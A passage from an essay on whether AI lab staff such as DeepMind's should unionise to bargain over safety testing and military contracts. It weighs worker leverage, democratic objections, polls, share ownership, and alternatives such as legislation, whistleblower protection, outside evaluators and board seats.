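The case for bargaining is weaker on military use, where staff often know little. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues had not heard about the Pentagon contract. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned in October, said Google itself seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Staff can say how often a model misreads an image, but they probably can't say how an officer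 uses the model's answer.

People outside the lab may understand military use better than its staff do. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, has questioned whether the military is deploying AI too fast to test it rigorously. An ethics body that judged military contracts would need members with experience like his as well as engineers.

### Bargaining before the leverage goes

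Lovely argues that AI researchers are near the peak of their power. Labs can't yet train better models without them, but the researchers are building systems meant to do their jobs. DeepMind's organisers want a union now for the same reason.

Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, thinks tech workers' leverage has already shrunk. She told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that after Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. The two views are compatible if top researchers are still scarce while other engineers are not. In that case, a union of the whole office depends heavily on a few people who could negotiate well for themselves.

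If Lovely is right, a good contract would also be hard to keep. A three-year agreement won in 2027 would expire in 2030, when AI may be doing much of the staff's research and a strike might hardly slow the lab down. New York's nurses had to strike in 2026 partly to keep staffing limits they already had, even though hospitals still needed them. Researchers who expect to lose their leverage would do better to use it for changes that outlast a contract, such as a new law or a permanent change in who controls the company.

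### Whether staff should limit what a government can buy

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind made a milder argument for dropping Google's weapons pledge, saying that nobody can take it for granted that democratic values will win. On either view, about a thousand well-paid researchers should not decide what an elected government's forces may use. Chicago's mayor raised a similar objection to settling housing policy in a teachers' contract.

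Daniel Castro, of the Washington think tank ITIF, accepts that companies have some role in setting limits. But in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026), he argued that "ad hoc standoffs" between the Pentagon and individual firms can't settle how the military uses AI, and that Congress should debate the rules openly and write them into law. His criticism applies to the Pentagon's threats as much as to a union's refusal.

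The staff's best reply is that a lab that declines to sell doesn't make defence policy, because the government can still buy from another company or change the law. Critics also say that refusal is pointless because a rival will take the contract. But if rivals can readily supply the Pentagon, the union hasn't overruled anybody, so the two objections can't both be fully right about the same refusal. The democratic objection is weaker still in London, where most DeepMind staff presumably can't vote in American or Israeli elections and neither government answers to the British public.

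US voters have some sympathy for limits on the military use of AI. Change Research found that 47% sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and 31% with Hegseth. In a poll of 1,976 US adults for ITIF in February, 79% said a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, according to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). But people who accept limits set by a company might not accept them from its staff.

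This argument is mainly about values, so no poll could settle it. Someone who thinks citizens owe their government help with defence will object even to an individual right to refuse. Someone who thinks nobody should have to help with killing will support that right, but may still reject a union veto, because it would also bind colleagues who want to do the work. The objection is much weaker against safety demands. No elected government has ordered the labs to release models before testing them properly, so a union that asks for more testing time overrules only its employer.

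### Rivals, shares and pay

There is good evidence that rivals will take military contracts that a lab turns down. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, and by May 2026 most of the large labs had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But a replacement may be slower or worse. Lovely reports that the US government became more dependent on Anthropic even after blacklisting it, because of the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Competition can weaken the union's case more on safety than on military use, because a lab that pauses may lose its place among the leaders and its influence over how others behave, rather than just one customer.

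Staff who own shares may also gain from faster development. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds $3 million of her employer's shares. If a six-month delay cut the share price by 10%, she would lose the equivalent of a year's pay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Many staff had expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Their motives were probably mixed, like those of the pilots who campaigned for larger crews, since the board had also explained its decision badly. But the largest known use of staff power at a frontier lab supported the chief executive against the board that was meant to restrain him.

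This objection is stronger against a pause than against limits on military sales, which bring in a small part of revenue at a company like Google. It also applies to unions outside the labs. One construction union says it has record membership and that its members work on over 90% of US data centre projects, according to Fortune (2026). By contrast, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United supports a bill to halt data centre construction until federal safeguards exist. An AI-lab union that wants help from the wider labor movement can't assume that other unions want AI to slow down.

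Members may also trade away their ethical demands. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Dan Freedman, a Google engineer in the Alphabet Workers Union, on the union's campaign for job security. Once members understand how the company will handle their jobs, he said, "then we can start making more powerful demands." That order makes sense for people who fear layoffs, but the later demands may never come. A union could reduce this risk by promising its members a separate vote before negotiators drop any demand on safety or military use.

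### What workers have told pollsters

The best survey of US AI professionals' views on military-funded work found them divided. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked whether they felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about AI work funded by a Department of Defense grant or contract. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026), by contrast, has claimed that tech workers are "united" in wanting their employers to stay out of "the business of war".

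In an experiment within the survey, 86% of respondents were willing to help predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, but only 42% would work on headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle. Each figure comes from about 20 people. If their employer bid for the headset contract, respondents most often said they would avoid working on it, and few said they would resign or protest in public. A right to refuse would suit people like these better than a campaign to end the contract.

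Only 4% of the people invited took part, and they answered in spring 2020, before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and before their industry had built anything like Gemini. Opinion may have changed since then, but In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* (2026), which is sympathetic to the protesters, still describes them as a small fraction of the workforce.

Surveys on unions come mainly from Blind, an anonymous network for tech employees. In 2019 it asked whether they believed they needed a union. Amazon had the highest share who said yes, at 39.1%, according to Dice's *Union Fever at Tech’s Biggest Firms is Weak* (2019), which reports 2,985 respondents. In 2024, 67% of the 1,901 US tech professionals Blind surveyed said they would join a union if their company offered one (Voronoi). At Google fewer than half said so, according to Slashdot's *67% of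 American Tech Workers Interested In Joining a Union*. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure how far opinion moved, and Blind users may be unhappier at work than their colleagues.

The largest survey on safety, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, rather than lab staff specifically. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A union would probably find it easier to unite members behind more time for safety testing than behind a pause.

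### Urgent fixes and careful people

According to ITPro, Google says it wants to preserve "respectful, direct dialogue" with its staff, and managers have a practical reason to prefer it. If hackers discover on a Friday how to make a model write malware, engineers need to fix the model that weekend. A contract that required 60 days' notice of every change to a model would be dangerous, but an exception for urgent safety fixes would solve this.

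A research strike is harder to make safe, because people who stop improving a model may also stop fixing it. The union could exempt safety work, as British nurses exempted intensive care and chemotherapy when they went on strike in December 2022.

A right to refuse could also leave military work to the people who worry about it least. If the engineers most concerned about mistaken targets transfer to other projects, their remaining colleagues may check the system less carefully. In the 2020 survey, people who favoured Pentagon work found the chance to influence the department a compelling reason to do it. But careful people are already leaving, and Liguori and Kirsch might have stayed if they could have refused military work, though she came to doubt general-purpose AI as a whole. A lab could test which effect is larger by offering the right for a year and counting transfers and resignations.

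### Laws, whistleblowers, evaluators and boards

A union contract is only one way to restrain a lab, and the alternatives differ in what they can compel.

| Means | What it can compel | Main gap on safety | Main gap on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | The employer to keep the terms it signed | The lab can decline to discuss a pause | The lab can decline to discuss customers, and rivals can still sell |
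| Legislation | Every lab within its reach, and the government itself | Labs may write the details | The government would have to limit its own forces |
| Whistleblower protection | The employer not to punish a report | Nobody may have to act on it | It seldom covers leaks of classified information |
| Outside evaluators | Little, unless a law or contract gives them access | The lab may choose what they see | They may lack security clearance |
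| Board oversight | Managers to stop a release or a deal | Investors and staff can resist | Directors may want the revenue |

Legislation has the widest reach, and it largely avoids the problem Anthropic cited for dropping the pause. So far, legislation deals mostly with safety. Voluntary policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework, and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Congress could restrict how the Pentagon uses AI, which no union contract can do, but a bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

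Whistleblower protection helps most when somebody else has the power to act on a report, and staff must also trust the protection. Google says it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation, but Liguori told the BBC that people at DeepMind were "scared of retaliation". A union representative could help by accompanying the person who makes the report, even if the union had no say over products.

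Outside evaluators can check a lab's claims, and they have less stake in the result than its managers or staff. Anthropic's policy has a section on external review, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can rewrite that section. A union could ask for a contract clause barring the lab from punishing employees for answering an evaluator's questions truthfully. Such a clause concerns discipline, so a US lab would probably have to bargain over it.

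A board has the most direct power because it can dismiss the chief executive, but OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that they could not use that power when nearly all the staff opposed them. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' organising at Columbia University, told Bansal that the law could require companies to give board seats to elected worker representatives. In Germany, workers already elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, though the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Worker directors at a lab would see its plans for training and military sales before the company carried them out, while a union with no right to bargain over either subject would not. But these directors would also owe duties to the company, and the colleagues who elected them might own shares in it.
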